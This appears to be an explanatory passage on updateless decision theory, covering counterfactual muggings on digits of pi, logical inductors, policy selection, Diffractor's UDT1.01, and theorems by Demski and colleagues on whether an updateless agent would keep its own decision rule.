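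This problem does not arise when no predictor uses the digit. Even with a fixed logical prior, the best policy is to calculate the digit and give the quiz host the right answer.

### Doubts from logical inductors

Researchers have tried to make logical priors precise with logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Many programs bet on the statements, and the inductor sets its probabilities so that no efficient program can exploit them indefinitely.

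After discussions with Demski, a forum writer considered an inductor so advanced that it knows the digit before it chooses a policy. Depending on the digit, Omega either offers $2 or asks for $1. If Omega will offer money, the agent expects to gain about $2 from a policy of paying, and adopts it. If Omega will ask for money, the agent expects paying to lose about $1 and adopts a policy of refusing, so it can collect the prize and never has to pay.

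But to award the prize, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. The programs in the market calculate digits of pi in many ways, some disguised, so Omega would have to alter a great deal of mathematics to change all their results. If it alters only the obvious calculations, two agents may receive different prizes because one hides its calculations better. The writer concluded that the problem unfairly rewards agents for how they think.

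A commenter answered with a version that requires no false mathematics. At first, nobody can calculate whether the digit is odd or even, and Omega estimates the probability that the agent will later pay $1 if it is odd. Once everyone can calculate the digit, Omega gives the agent $10 with that probability if it is even, and the agent chooses whether to pay $1 if it is odd. An agent that Omega expects to pay has an ex ante value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. This version avoids the writer's objection because Omega only has to be uncertain about the digit, and the case for paying remains.

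The writer also showed when an agent should learn something before it chooses a policy. In a mugging with a $2 prize and a $1 payment, the agent can look at an extra bit that matches the result of the toss 75% of the time. Always paying is worth $0.50. If Omega leaves the extra bit as it is when it works out what the agent would do, the agent should pay only when the bit favours the prize. This is worth

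0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

The agent can safely update on whatever Omega holds fixed in this way. If Omega also varies the extra bit, the agent may do better to choose its policy before observing it.

### Choosing the policy early

An agent whose mathematical beliefs improve over time could choose a policy early and let that policy determine how it uses later results. Demski proposes this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and applies the policy to the new results.

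Suppose the brief run can calculate the thousandth digit of pi but not the millionth. If Omega uses the millionth digit, the agent chooses to pay before it knows the parity, and later keeps to that choice. If Omega uses the thousandth digit and it is even, the agent already knows this when it chooses, so it refuses. Choosing earlier would make the agent pay in more cases, but the choice would rest on less sensible beliefs. Demski admits that the method has no principled way to choose the moment and calls it a "dirty hack".

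The method also gives the usual updateless answer to XOR blackmail, which is to refuse to pay. It appears to fail in a problem where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only as an experiment. The agent eventually finds a proof that crossing is bad and stops crossing, even if it began with good beliefs.

One reader suggested choosing in several stages, with an even earlier inductor choosing how the early one chooses. A reply pointed out that this protects the agent from more kinds of harmful knowledge but also gives more power to the least sensible beliefs.

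In policy selection, the agent updates on what it knew at the chosen moment and plans for everything it learns afterwards. Updating on something the agent learned before that moment can do harm if a predictor responds to it. If the agent learns after that moment that it is raining, and no predictor responds to rain, the policy can still make full use of that information.

### Observations that no plan covers

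Diffractor, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, doubts that an agent can plan for everything it will learn. Ten yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 sequences. With two possible acts for each sequence, there are 2^1024 policies, a number with more than 300 digits. A predictor could reward each policy differently.

Diffractor therefore distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones. To compare policies, the agent has to calculate things like the expected utility of each policy, or how its actions in one situation affect its chances in another. The results affect what it does, so they are observations too. If it tried to plan responses to them, it would need further calculations to choose that larger plan, and those would produce more results it had not planned for.

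The agent can choose in advance what to do if it rains. But it may be able to learn only by calculation that the predictor does not respond to what it does in the rain. It may then have to use the result to decide whether it can safely update on the rain, without having chosen beforehand how to react to that result.

Diffractor accepts this and sets a weaker goal than complete updatelessness, which is that an agent that thinks should never do worse than one that commits itself to an act using only plannable information. Diffractor derived a procedure called UDT1.01 for this goal. In any plannable situation, mixing in a little of UDT1.01 improves the agent's way of deciding at least as much as mixing in a little of any rival procedure. The proof needs assumptions that Diffractor finds worryingly strong, and the procedure does not work if one simply plugs in a logical inductor.

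### Updating on calculations only

A commenter under Soto's post proposed a simpler division: update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the more common problems with predictors. But it would refuse to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi. The commenter accepted this loss because such offers seemed unlikely to be common, and thought the agent could sometimes avoid it by committing in advance.

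Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted whether one can separate knowledge gained by reasoning from knowledge gained by observation. Even if everyone drew the line in the same place, some agents might benefit from refusing to update on calculations. And an agent that wants to commit in advance has to do so before it has thought much, so it may make a bad commitment. The commenter thought the line was clear, since one can specify what enters through the agent's senses and what it computes internally.

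That definition is clear, but it can treat the same fact differently depending on how the agent learns it. An agent that works out in its head that the digit is even refuses to pay Omega, but one that reads the same result on a calculator pays, because the reading is an observation. Under the proposal, the agent also does not update on rain, whether or not any predictor responds to what it does in the rain, but does update on a digit it calculates itself, even if Omega responds to what it does about that digit.

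### Would an updateless agent keep its own rule?

An agent that can rewrite itself might replace its decision rule if it expected another rule to do better. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give conditions under which an updateless agent has no reason to replace its rule. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once and whose utility depends only on how it behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. For every policy that includes a change to the agent itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the change. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its circuits and then act as it would have after the rewiring. Both policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

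Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every act, so the agent never has to trust its later self. They therefore also study Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses each act separately. One theorem assumes that the separate choices are well coordinated. In another, the agent knows that it will follow the same rule later but doesn't know which acts the rule will select. This second theorem assumes, among other things, that each change to the agent alters only one of its responses and that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption about later choices to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move.

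The assumption that only behaviour matters is a strong one. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post imagined a person programming an AI to take some act, and the AI deciding on the same act a thousand years later. The person's decision probably resembles those of other people, while the AI's resembles those of other AIs, so the two decisions might be evidence of different things. Demski thought it was in the spirit of UDT to exclude such cases by assumption, but the commenter doubted that the assumption would usually hold in practice.

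The theorems use the same prior to evaluate every modification, so they show that the agent would keep its rule but not that its prior is good. They also don't require the agent to adopt a special rule to un-update on rain. Judged by its prior, an agent that modified itself to update on the rain would do equally well if updating is safe, and the modification could only make it worse off if updating is unsafe.

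Demski and colleagues address such evidence more directly with a biased coin. The agent initially considers every bias equally likely, and Omega shows it some practice tosses before the final one. If the final toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may give the agent $100. If there are ten practice tosses and all land heads, the probability that the final toss also lands heads is 11/12.

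In the first version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after these ten heads. Paying is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, or about −$0.83, so the agent should refuse. In the second version, the probability that Omega gives the $100 on tails is the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice results it might have seen. Ten heads have a prior probability of 1/11, so being willing to pay after them raises the chance of the prize on tails by 1/11. Tails has a prior probability of one half, so this adds 0.5 × (1/11) × $100, or about $4.55, to the expected value before the practice flips. The expected cost is (1/11) × (11/12) × $10, or about $0.83, so the agent should pay.

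They conclude that an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated on information exactly when Omega also uses that information in its reasoning about the other branch. This is true for these two Omegas but not for every predictor. The bare-input Omega leaves out the weather, yet the best policy still refuses to pay in the rain, as an updating agent would. The paper's more general condition does cover this case. It is close to the earlier test for safe updating but allows for negligible effects on the other branches.

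Demski and colleagues would like to extend this condition to knowledge gained by calculation, but they have not settled what should count as an observation in that case. They suggest the agent's entire state of belief, though a statement listing all those beliefs would be far longer than any to which a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability.
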